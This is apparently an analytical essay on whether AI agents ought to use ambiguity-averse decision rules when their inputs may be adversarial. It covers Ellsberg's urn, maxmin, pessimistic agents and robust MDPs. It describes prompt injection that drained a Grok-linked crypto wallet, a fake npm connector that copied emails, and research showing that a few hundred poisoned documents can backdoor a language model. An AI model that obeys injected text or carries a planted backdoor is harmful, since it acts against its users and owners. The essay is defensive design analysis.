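# Should AI Agents Be Ambiguity-Averse When Their Inputs May Be Adversarial?

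## The decision an agent faces when it cannot trust what it reads

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, making payments or running code, with little supervision. It works in a loop in which the model produces an output, and the surrounding software executes it as a search, command or message and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. Much of that text comes from strangers. An agent that sorts a company's mail reads whatever anyone sends it, and some senders try to make it do things its owner would never allow.

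An agent has to act on some of what it reads, but it seldom has a good estimate of how likely an attack is. Decision theorists use the word "ambiguity" for uncertainty with unknown probabilities. Many people are ambiguity-averse, meaning that, other things equal, they prefer options with known probabilities to options with unknown ones. Economists have long disagreed about whether this preference is wise or a mistake. For AI agents it becomes a design question, because somebody has to choose the agent's decision rule, and the probability of an attack depends on an opponent.

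### How an attacker reaches an agent

Prompt injection is text that a third party places in material an agent reads, meant to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The attacker needs only control over a document or web page that the agent will open, not access to the model or the user's account. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists that control as a separate capability in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. NIST calls this the indirect form, to distinguish it from cases where the attacker is the person typing into the system.

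In May 2026 an attacker on the social network X tricked two connected agents, xAI's chatbot Grok and the cryptocurrency bot Bankrbot, into sending 3 billion DRB tokens out of a wallet. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, valued the tokens at 150,000 to 200,000 US dollars. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the founder of Bankr, the service behind the wallet, said that nobody at xAI administered it and that Grok's X account alone controlled it. About 80% of the funds came back, and the rest remained in dispute. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on", because agents take on more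 tasks and more kinds of content while attackers keep changing their approach.

An attacker can also use tool manipulation, which means altering a tool that an agent relies on, or the results it returns, so that an ordinary call does something the user did not intend. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other firms' software, found that somebody had published a fake Postmark connector on npm, a public library of software packages. The impostor built up trust over fifteen versions, then released one that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

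Data poisoning happens earlier still, when an attacker plants false or malicious examples in the data from which a model learns or retrieves. Developers collect training text from a vast range of sources, and NIST warns that poisoned examples may be very hard to find in a large corpus. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports laboratory experiments suggesting that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, rather than a percentage of the training data as earlier studies had assumed. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments), and 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, though the largest models had seen more than twenty times as much clean data. A model can therefore be compromised even when almost all of its training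 data is clean.

These cases suggest why an agent would struggle to estimate the probability that it is under attack. With an injected email, only one message is in doubt, and the agent can at least weigh it against its other information. The fake connector is a harder case because its fifteen harmless versions would have given a sensible person good reason to trust it. A poisoned model may have lost some of the judgement it needs to estimate the probability at all.

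### Risk and ambiguity: Ellsberg's urn

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where numerical probabilities are available, as with a roulette wheel, from uncertainty that can't be measured. A standard reply is that the second category is more or less empty, because a person's bets reveal their probabilities. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on a fair coin landing heads treats rain as more than 50% likely, even if they say they don't know the probability. This reply goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and the statistician Leonard Savage worked it out in full. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as though they held a single probability for every event and followed expected utility, the rule that multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and picks the option with the highest total.

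Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), produced a small example in which many reasonable people do no such thing. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion nobody has disclosed. Someone will draw one ball at random, and the bets pay as follows, in dollars:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
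|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People very often choose bet I over bet II, and the same people choose bet IV over bet III. Each choice looks sensible alone, and both favor the bet with known odds. Bet I wins with a probability of exactly one third, while bet II could win with any probability from zero to two thirds. Bet IV wins with a probability of exactly two thirds, while bet III could win with any probability from one third to one.

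No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring I to II means treating red as more likely than black. Preferring IV to III means treating "black or yellow" as more likely than "red or yellow", and since yellow is in both, that means treating black as more likely than red. This contradiction holds whatever the size of the prize. The preferences violate what Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options pay the same in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and III and IV both pay 100 dollars, so yellow should be irrelevant to each choice.

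Risk aversion cannot explain this, since risk-averse people still assign probabilities to outcomes. Guarding against the worst payoff cannot explain it either, because all four bets can pay nothing. Ellsberg concluded that people also consider how good their information about the likelihoods is, in addition to the value of the outcomes and their relative likelihood. He called this factor ambiguity and said it depends on the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity'" of the information. Ambiguity can therefore be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources conflict or deserve little trust.

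The urn example is limited as evidence about rationality. Ellsberg gathered the responses informally and said that controlled experiments were still needed. He found it telling that several people who knew the axioms well, including Savage, kept their choices after considering the contradiction. Others, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson, sided with the axioms. The example therefore shows that thoughtful people can be ambiguity-averse on reflection, but it doesn't settle whether they ought to be.

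Two details of Ellsberg's discussion apply directly to agents under attack. The chooser at the urn knows that red has a probability of exactly one third, but not how the remaining two thirds are split. The chooser therefore has a set of probability models, ranging from no black balls to sixty, and little reason to favour any of them. Later theorists call this an uncertainty set, or a set of priors. Ellsberg also had deceivers in mind. His examples of ambiguous matters include "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent", and he remarked that a subject can always ask whether the experimenter has rigged the urn and, if so, to what end. The urn's contents stay fixed once the experimenter has filled it, whereas an attacker can watch what an agent does and send more forgeries if they work.

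### The approval email

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an ordinary office email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email need not contain anything that looks like a planted command. The agent cannot tell whether the department head approved the refund, and a defence that stops it from relying on any outside content will make it ignore real approvals along with invented ones.

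Take a close relative of that message. An email reaches an agent that handles a firm's payments, and the sender claims that the responsible manager has approved a payment. The agent can pay, ask its user first, or decline. Illustrative payoffs make the choice precise:

| Option | Approval genuine | Approval forged |
|---|---|---|
| Act (pay) | +10 | −190 |
| Ask the user | +8 | −2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

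Asking lowers utility by 2 in either case, because it takes the user's time and patience. It otherwise gives the right result, because the table assumes the user can always tell a genuine approval from a forged one. The figures are utilities, so the −190 already includes any extra aversion to large losses. Ambiguity aversion would have to be added separately.

Let *q* be the probability that the approval is a forgery. The expected utilities are then:

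- Act: 10(1 − *q*) − 190*q* = 10 − 200*q*
- Ask: 8(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 8 − 10*q*
- Decline: 0

An agent that maximises expected utility pays without asking when 10 − 200*q* is greater than 8 − 10*q*, which holds for *q* below 1/95, or about 1.05%. It asks when *q* is between about 1.05% and 80%, and declines above 80%, where the expected utility of asking, 8 − 10*q*, is negative. If nobody is available to ask, the agent pays when *q* is below 5% and declines above that.

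The lower threshold is the penalty for asking (2) divided by how much asking improves the outcome when the email is a forgery, before subtracting that penalty (190). If the penalty were halved, the agent should start asking when the probability of forgery reaches about half a percent. If it were above 9.5, asking would never be the best choice. The reliability of the user's answer affects the upper threshold much more than the lower one. If a tired user approves one forgery in twenty, asking about a forged email is worth −11.5 on average instead of −2. The lower threshold then rises only to 1.1%, but the upper one falls from 80% to 41%.

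Some products let users stop the agent from asking before it acts. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the firm Manifold Security found a way for other browser extensions to make Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, read a user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had turned on the "Act without asking" mode.

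So far *q* has been a known number. Suppose instead that the agent's evidence only places *q* somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. Paying is then worth anything from +9.8 to −10, and asking anything from +7.99 to +7. The agent should pay if *q* is 0.5% and ask if it is 3%, so the action that maximizes expected utility depends on which figure somebody picks from the range. Ambiguity matters only when the plausible values of *q* fall on both sides of a threshold where the best action changes. If the evidence put *q* between 2% and 60%, a much wider range, asking would be best at every value and the ambiguity would make no difference to what the agent does.

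An agent that pays on a forged approval loses 188 compared with asking, while one that asks about a genuine approval loses only 2 compared with paying at once. This difference explains much of the appeal of caution in this example, but it does not by itself call for ambiguity aversion. Expected utility already takes it into account, so an agent maximizing expected utility pays only when the probability of forgery is below one in 95.

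### When the genuine and the forged case look identical

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a short theorem about when an agent with a better model would still face this dilemma because it could not recognise forgeries.

They divide what an agent has before it into verified evidence and unverified information, and count everything: the message, the history of the conversation, the agent's memory, the output of its tools and the results of any checks. Now take two situations. In one the approval is genuine and paying is appropriate. In the other an attacker has produced the same unverified material, nothing in the verified evidence contradicts it, and paying is inappropriate. If everything the agent observes is the same in both, then for any policy, including one that chooses at random,

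(chance of paying in the forged case) + (chance of blocking in the genuine case) = 1.

An agent's policy sets the probability *p* that it pays, given what it observes. The agent observes the same thing whether the request is genuine or forged, so *p* is the same in both cases. It pays the forgery with probability *p* and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. If the agent always responds to the same input in the same way, *p* is either 0 or 1, so it either always blocks the genuine request or always pays the forgery.

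If an agent cannot tell forged payment requests from genuine ones and pays on 90% of these emails, it will pay on 90% of the forgeries and refuse 10% of the genuine requests. Training can change *p*, the share of emails it pays on, but this lowers one error rate only by raising the other by the same amount. A more intelligent agent would do no better with the same information.

The theorem treats both errors alike and doesn't determine which *p* to choose, which depends on the payoffs and *q*. A policy that pays with probability *p* and otherwise declines has an expected utility of *p*(10 − 200*q*), which is highest at *p* = 1 when *q* is below 5% and at *p* = 0 when *q* is above 5%. Tossing a coin limits the larger of the two error rates to one half, but someone who knew *q* would never do better by tossing it. The theorem establishes that some error is unavoidable in these cases, but how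 to divide that error depends on *q*, which the agent may not know.

How widely the proof applies depends on how often such pairs occur, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that they occur in every deployment. The condition is hard to meet, because a forged email does not form such a pair with the genuine one if their routing data differ or if the forgery contradicts a record the agent can look up. A careless agent may still fall for that forgery. The proof also assumes a standard for which actions are appropriate, and cannot supply one.

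Once the agent learns from a trusted check whether the manager approved the payment, the two situations no longer look the same, and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, comparison with external records, and consulting the user. The "ask" row of the payoff table represents such a check, which lowers the payoff by 2. The theorem therefore matters most when no check is available, when checking would lower the payoff too much, or when the user can't recognize a forgery either.

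Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect those circumstances to become more common as agents become more autonomous, because attackers can invent new contexts endlessly while each check covers only some of them. They prove a conditional version of this claim: if every available arrangement of checks leaves at least one action with an indistinguishable pair, the trade-off remains under every arrangement. Whether that condition holds depends on the deployment. A system that releases money only on a signed approval may have eliminated indistinguishable pairs for payments, but an assistant that answers customers' letters probably still faces them.

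### Four positions

When nobody can supply *q*, people disagree about what an agent, or its designers, should do. One position is to plan for the worst case. The agent scores each option by its lowest expected utility over all the probabilities it cannot rule out, then takes the option with the highest score, a rule known as maxmin. A second position is to model the attacker as someone with aims, costs and a limited budget, and to work out from these how likely a forgery is and how that likelihood changes with the agent's own behaviour. A third is to give ambiguity some weight but let the designer limit how cautious the agent is, so that the most pessimistic guess does not decide everything. A fourth is to restrict what the agent may do, so that no email, genuine or forged, can set off a payment by itself, and the value of *q* matters much less.

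## The case for deciding by the worst case

Planning for the worst case has had a standard formula in economics since the 1980s. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, score an option *f* by

*J*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E[*u*(*f*) | *P*]

where *C* is the uncertainty set, *u* is utility, and E[*u*(*f*) | *P*] is the option's expected utility if the probability model *P* is correct. The chooser takes the option with the highest score. If *C* holds a single model, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

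Maxmin reproduces the common choices at Ellsberg's urn. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) explains that a maxmin chooser values a bet on black as if none of the 60 unknown balls were black, and a bet against black as if all of them were. A narrower range of probabilities for black gives the same choices, as long as it includes values both below and above one third.

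### Maxmin and the approval email

Suppose one agent has evidence that *q*, the probability that the approval is forged, is between 0.1% and 5%, while another has no evidence and so allows any value from 0% to 100%.

| Option | Lowest expected utility, *q* from 0.1% to 5% | Lowest expected utility, *q* from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act (pay) | 0 | −190 |
| Ask the user | 7.5 | −2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

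The first agent asks. The second declines every payment, because its set includes a model in which all approvals are forged, and under that model asking only wastes the user's time. It gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 2. An agent switches from asking to declining when the top of its range for *q* passes 80%, so its behaviour depends heavily on which values of *q* someone ruled out.

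The bottom of the range doesn't affect the choice. Paying and asking both become less valuable as *q* rises, and declining is always worth 0, so every option has its lowest expected utility at the highest *q* in the set. Maxmin therefore picks what an expected utility maximiser would pick using that value, so an agent with the range 0.1% to 5% behaves like one that believes *q* is 5%. The same holds for any decision in which a higher chance of attack never improves an option.

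This weakens the email example as an argument for ambiguity aversion. Someone who thinks the agent should ask can get that result by maximising expected utility with a cautious estimate of *q*.

### Two price feeds

The two rules differ in kind when different options do badly under different models. Suppose an agent has to report a price and can read it from one of three feeds. An attacker has corrupted either feed A or feed B, so exactly one of those two is right. Given the evidence, the probability *p* that feed A is right is between 0.3 and 0.7. The third feed, which auditors have checked, is right with a known probability of 0.45. A correct price is worth 100 and a wrong one is worth nothing.

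Relying on feed A is worth 100*p*, and relying on feed B is worth 100(1 − *p*). Each is worth 30 at worst, A when *p* is 0.3 and B when *p* is 0.7. The audited feed is worth 45, so a maxmin agent that must choose one of the three takes it.

No expected utility maximiser would make the maxmin agent's choice. Whatever *p* is, one of the two unaudited feeds is right with probability at least one half, so the better of them is worth at least 50. The maxmin agent makes its choice by assuming that *p* is 0.3 when it evaluates feed A and 0.7 when it evaluates feed B, though *p* cannot be both.

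The agent could also toss a coin and use feed A on heads and feed B on tails. The toss is worth ½ × 100*p* + ½ × 100(1 − *p*) = 50 for every value of *p*. A maxmin agent that can toss a coin therefore prefers the toss to the audited feed. This mostly removes the conflict with expected utility, since someone who believed that *p* was one half would also be content with the toss. John von Neumann's minimax theorem generalises this. If an agent has finitely many options, can randomise freely among them, and has an uncertainty set that is closed and convex (it contains every average of its members), then the agent's maxmin policy maximises expected utility under some model in the set.

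Against an attacker, the toss helps only while its result is secret. If the attacker learns the result before choosing which feed to corrupt, the guarantee falls back to 30 and the audited feed is better. The same happens if the attacker can predict the toss, for instance because the agent's software generates it from the clock. The agent also has to abide by the result. If the coin lands heads and the agent applies maxmin again, it will score feed A at 30 and the audited feed at 45, and will switch to the audited feed unless its designer has committed it in advance to following the toss.

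Randomising also requires options that fail in different circumstances. Feed A fails when feed B works, so a coin toss between them averages out the attacker's choice. With the approval email, paying and asking are both at their worst when *q* is highest. A coin toss between them is also at its worst then, so its worst case is never better than the better of their two worst cases.

### The axioms behind the rule

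Gilboa and Schmeidler derive maxmin from conditions on preferences, much as Savage derived expected utility. Their options can be mixed like the two feeds. In each state of the world, an equal mixture of *f* and *g* gives a half chance of what *f* would yield and a half chance of what *g* would yield. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep several conventional axioms. The chooser can rank all options consistently, small enough changes in the mixing proportions do not reverse a strict preference, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

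The standard theory adds an axiom called independence. If someone prefers *f* to *g*, then mixing both with a third option *h*, in the same proportion, should leave the preference unchanged. A maxmin agent cannot accept this. It is indifferent between feed A and feed B, which both score 30. Mixing feed B with itself still gives feed B, at 30, but mixing feed A equally with feed B gives the coin toss, which scores 50 because the two feeds hedge each other. The agent therefore prefers the second mixture, even though it was indifferent between the feeds.

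Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with a weaker axiom, certainty independence, which applies only when *h* yields the same thing in every state. Mixing in such an option hedges nothing, so there is less reason for it to change a preference. Their other distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that an agent indifferent between *f* and *g* consider any mixture of the two at least as good as either, so the agent never objects to hedging between them.

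A graph of the two-state case shows how these axioms produce a set of probabilities. We plot each option as a point whose horizontal coordinate is its utility if feed A is right and whose vertical coordinate is its utility if feed B is right. Feed A is at (100, 0), feed B is at (0, 100), and the coin toss is at (50, 50), the midpoint of the line between them. We then shade every point that the agent considers at least as good as a guaranteed utility of 30.

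Uncertainty aversion means that the shaded region has no dents, because a mixture of two options on its edge must also lie in the region. Any region without dents can be formed by straight cuts, each removing everything on one side of a line. Certainty independence makes every cut pass through the point (30, 30), so each line has the form *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = 30, where the left-hand side is the expected utility of the point (*x*, *y*) when feed A is right with probability *p*. An option is therefore at least as good as a certain 30 exactly when its lowest expected utility, across the values of *p* given by the cuts, is at least 30. In this example, the cuts that matter are at *p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.7. Certainty independence also gives the region the same shape at every other level of utility, so the same set of probabilities applies to all comparisons.

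Gilboa and Schmeidler prove this for any number of states. They also prove the converse, that every maxmin chooser satisfies the axioms. Finally, they show that only one closed, convex set fits a given chooser, unless that chooser is indifferent between all options.

The set in this theorem is derived from a person's preferences and need not match any evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler's alternative reading is more useful to the designer of an agent, who has to choose a set before there are any preferences to observe. They note that *C* could instead be the collection of distributions that might govern a statistical problem. Their axioms would then support the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950 for experimenters without a known prior distribution. Neither reading specifies how wide the set should be.

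One objection is that these axioms describe a human weakness. Earlier experiments found that people who avoid unknown probabilities also tend to misjudge two-stage gambles with known probabilities, such as a coin toss that decides which deck of cards to draw from. If ambiguity aversion were only a failure to multiply probabilities correctly, a machine that can do so should not copy it. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared 84 actuaries at a professional congress with 125 university students, all of whom bet on cards from decks of known or unknown composition. The actuaries were also ambiguity-averse, but their aversion was not strongly linked to how they judged two-stage gambles. This makes it less likely that ambiguity aversion is only a calculation error. The study does not settle whether the aversion is rational, since experts may share a preference that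 they would be better off without.

### A game against a hostile nature

Economists often describe maxmin as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent picks an option, and an imaginary opponent called nature then picks the model in *C* that hurts the agent most. Nature can pick any model in *C* without penalty but none outside it. If *C* includes forgery rates only up to 5%, the agent takes full account of a 5% rate but ignores a 5.1% rate.

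Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace this sharp boundary with a price. Their rule scores an option by

*V*(*f*) = min over all *P* of { E[*u*(*f*) | *P*] + *c*(*P*) }

where *c*(*P*) is what nature pays to use the model *P*. A cheap model influences the decision a great deal and an expensive one very little. Maxmin is the special case in which the price is zero inside *C* and infinite outside it.

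In another special case, multiplier preferences, the designer names a single best-guess model. Nature's choice of model then incurs a penalty equal to a constant θ times the relative entropy between that model and the best guess. Relative entropy measures how quickly data from the chosen model would discredit the best guess. A high θ means that the agent trusts the best guess. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, Strzalecki connects θ to observable choices, so θ can be measured.

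In the approval email example, with a best guess of *q* = 0.5%, paying has the higher expected utility, at 9 against 7.95 for asking. With θ set to 100, nature minimises the score for paying by raising *q* to about 3.6%. This lowers the expected utility of paying to 2.8, and adding nature's penalty of 4.0 gives a score of about 6.9. Nature can do little to lower the score for asking, which stays at about 7.9, so the agent asks.

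If every payoff in the table were a tenth as large, the same agent would pay, because paying would score about 0.89 and asking about 0.79. Maxmin rules out this sensitivity to the stakes because it satisfies certainty independence. Under that axiom, an agent that asks about a large payment must also ask about a small one if the payoffs keep the same proportions. Maccheroni and colleagues weaken the axiom so that adding the same amount to every payoff still doesn't change the agent's choice, but multiplying every payoff by the same number may.

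However, Machina and Siniscalchi point out that when all the options depend on unknown probabilities, the multiplier rule ranks them exactly as expected utility would for someone with the best-guess model and a stronger dislike of risk. As with maxmin and the email, a critic could get the same behaviour from expected utility without mentioning ambiguity.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* describes a worst-case rule that applies no penalty to a set of trusted models, but penalizes those in a surrounding "protective belt" more the further they are from the set. A payments agent could apply no penalty to the forgery rates its firm has experienced and penalize higher ones. The possibility of an unprecedented wave of forgeries would then have some influence on its decisions without dictating them.

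### When the opponent is real

The best argument for worst-case planning is that an AI agent may have a real opponent, whereas the hostile opponent in Ellsberg's urn problem is imaginary. An attacker can test forged emails privately on a copy of the agent, discard the ones that fail, and send only the one that works. Suppose an agent correctly handles 99 out of every 100 kinds of forgery. Its average performance is excellent, but an attacker who finds the one kind it mishandles will send nothing else, so the agent's results will depend entirely on its worst input.

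Past frequencies are a poor guide here, because attackers produced them in response to the defences of the time. The fake Postmark connector's record looked best just before the theft began. If an attacker can see the agent's policy, can bring about any model in the uncertainty set, and wants the agent to do as badly as possible, then the maxmin score is an accurate forecast of what the agent will get.

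Those are demanding conditions. A thief wants money, and gains nothing from many of the things that would hurt the agent. For *q* to reach 100%, an attacker would also have to stop real managers from approving real payments, which attackers normally can't do. The argument supports planning for the worst case in what an attacker controls, such as the wording of a forgery. It gives much less support to declining every payment because *q* might be anything.

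Irreversible losses are a second reason for caution. An agent that underestimates the rate of forgery can usually correct its estimate after a few small losses, but not if the first loss is a published secret or a deleted archive with no backup. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent that learns from rewards must keep exploring if its design guarantees that its performance will approach the best possible in every computable environment. Under an assumption about its actual environment, such an agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated.

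To weigh a ruinous loss by expected utility, an agent needs a probability for the loss as well as a very large negative utility. When the agent could learn that probability only from the disaster itself, it has no safe way to find it out, so ambiguity is hardest to remove where mistakes do the most harm.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn this concern into a design for a learning agent. The agent starts with a list of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's observations and rewards after any history of actions. It assigns each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over those models.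 This is maxmin with an uncertainty set that the agent rebuilds from its evidence at every step. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a program already known to be safe, that can choose actions on its behalf. To decide whether to defer, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its current beliefs, then calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest reward possible.

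Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, although one always gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to take that action more than half the time.

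Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let *E* be such an event. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time, except when the mentor picks the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

where *w* is the prior probability of the true world-model and *c* is a positive constant that depends on *E*. The proof imagines a double of the true model that agrees with it in every respect until *E* happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as *E* has not happened, no evidence can count against the double without counting equally against the truth. If β is high enough, the double therefore remains among the models the agent considers. Any action that would bring about *E* then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds something better to do or defers to the mentor.

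The main attraction of this design is that nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. However, it requires a very high β. The constant *c* is the prior probability of the double divided by that of the true model. If the true model starts with a generous prior of 1% and its double is a hundredth as probable, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter observe that a long initial period with the mentor in control would raise *w* in practice. In a blog post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and questions how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough to inspire confidence in its safety.

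The proofs also assume that the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy are both on the agent's lists, and that a computation within set limits can recognise *E*. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent whose list omits the real attacker. The exact calculations are infeasible except for very simple lists, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

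Cohen's later post *Safety cases for Pessimism* sketches a version that developers might be able to train. An adversary learns a world-model that predicts the lowest rewards it can while still fitting the data almost as well as the best available model, and the agent trains inside that model. Cohen suggests limiting the pessimism to chosen questions, such as whether the agent is telling a lie. If the agent is still too cautious to be useful, Cohen considers this "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one". That description fits a payments agent that declines too often, but it fits less well for an agent whose job is to raise an alarm.

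In the approval email example, the pessimistic agent would protect the firm against some attacks. If a forged message asks it to send money to a country where the firm has never paid anyone, the payment would be unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the decision to its mentor. An attacker would do better to imitate a routine request. In the theorem, an event consists of histories the agent might observe together with an action it might take. If a forged approval looks exactly like a genuine one, any event that includes paying the forged request also includes paying the genuine one, so at a firm that pays such requests every week, the event is not unprecedented.

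## Worst-case planning over many steps

The approval email calls for a single decision, but an agent that pays a firm's bills makes many. It reads an invoice, looks up the supplier, checks the contract and pays, and an attacker may have tampered with what it receives at any of these steps. Early mistakes also change which choices remain. Planning for the worst case over a whole run requires an assumption about how the attacker's opportunities at different steps are related. That assumption can matter more than the width of the uncertainty set at any one step.

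### The robust Bellman equation

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (for instance "invoice read, supplier not yet checked"), actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and the agent's action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the task has no fixed end, a reward *t* steps away is usually multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1.

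A robust MDP specifies the transition probabilities only up to an uncertainty set. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2005, proves that the best achievable worst-case value *V*(*s*) of each state *s* satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of { min over *p* in *P*(*s*, *a*) of Σ *p*(*s*′) [ *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′) ] }

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The square bracket holds the reward for the current step, *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), plus the discounted value of carrying on from *s*′. The sum averages this over next states using a distribution *p*. An imaginary adversary picks the *p* that makes the average lowest, from the set *P*(*s*, *a*) of distributions that the agent can't rule out for action *a* in state *s*. The agent then takes the action with the highest of these minimums. If every set holds one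 distribution, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for MDPs, and if only one step remains, it is the maxmin rule.

For a task with a fixed end, the agent solves the equation backwards from the last step, where the values are the final payoffs. Otherwise, it can put any guess at the values into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 rounds.

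This theory was developed to handle inaccurate estimates rather than attackers. Nilim and El Ghaoui independently arrived at a similar recursion in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). They start from the observation that the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated transition probabilities. Their 2003 conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, reports that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's simulations with 500 states, each round took about twice as long as in the ordinary problem, which is still little computation.

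Iyengar also ran small simulations of deciding when to stop a process. If the estimated probabilities were correct, a robust policy designed for 95% confidence lost about 15% of the value that the ordinary policy achieved. Under the worst probabilities in the set, the robust policy was worth more than two and a half times as much as the ordinary one. The two policies seem to have differed in only a few critical states, which would explain how the robust policy protected so much while giving up so little value. Iyengar calls these results preliminary, and the random errors in the simulations are much milder than those an adversary would cause.

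### Rectangularity

The equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is valid only if the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for the others. Iyengar, following the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, calls this assumption rectangularity. Suppose that two unknown probabilities can each independently lie anywhere between 0 and 5%. The possible pairs fill a square, including the corner where both are 5%. If the two probabilities must instead add up to 5%, the possible pairs form a diagonal line that misses this corner, but a planner that takes the worst case for each probability separately will still plan for both being 5%.

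In the strictest version, every combination of state and action has its own independent set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) uses a looser version, in which the adversary makes one choice per state and that choice governs every action available there. In the example of the two price feeds, feed B is right exactly when feed A is wrong. The looser version preserves this link, so a coin toss between the feeds still guarantees an expected 50. In the strict version, the adversary can lower both feeds' chances of being right to 0.3 at once, so the toss is worth only 30 and the agent takes the audited feed at 45. An agent may need to randomise under the looser version, but Grand-Clément (2026) explains in lecture notes, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, that it never needs to under the strict one.

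Without rectangularity, even working out how badly one fixed policy can do is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément adapts a proof of this in which the agent has no choices and earns a reward only in its home state. The adversary picks the transitions, subject to a constraint that links all the states, and does the most damage by sending the agent through every other state before it returns home. Finding the worst case therefore requires deciding whether a network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once, which is itself NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that non-rectangular sets have no Bellman operator whose repeated use is sure to converge to the answer.

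Grand-Clément also proves a converse, which applies to any closed, bounded and convex uncertainty set in a problem with at least two states and two actions. If, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is best from all starting points at once, the set must be rectangular in the looser sense. A designer with a single task in mind may be able to do without rectangularity, but one who wants this guarantee for any task the agent might meet cannot. Research on faster methods for the looser version continues, for instance in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

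Letting the attacker choose afresh at each step also removes the agent's reason to learn. Suppose the agent needs ten prices in turn, has two feeds to choose from, and finds out after each price whether it was right. If the attacker has permanently corrupted one feed, the agent can pick a feed at random for the first price, then stay with it if the price was right and switch if it was wrong. It gets 9.5 prices right on average, whichever feed is corrupted. If the attacker can choose a feed again before every price, the agent learns nothing about the next price from the first result and can guarantee only 5 right on average. Grand-Clément works through an example with this structure and shows that, under rectangularity, an agent gains nothing from remembering its history when transition probabilities may change at every step. A designer who adopts that model for convenience will get an agent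 that keeps no record of which sources have misled it.

### Ten tool calls

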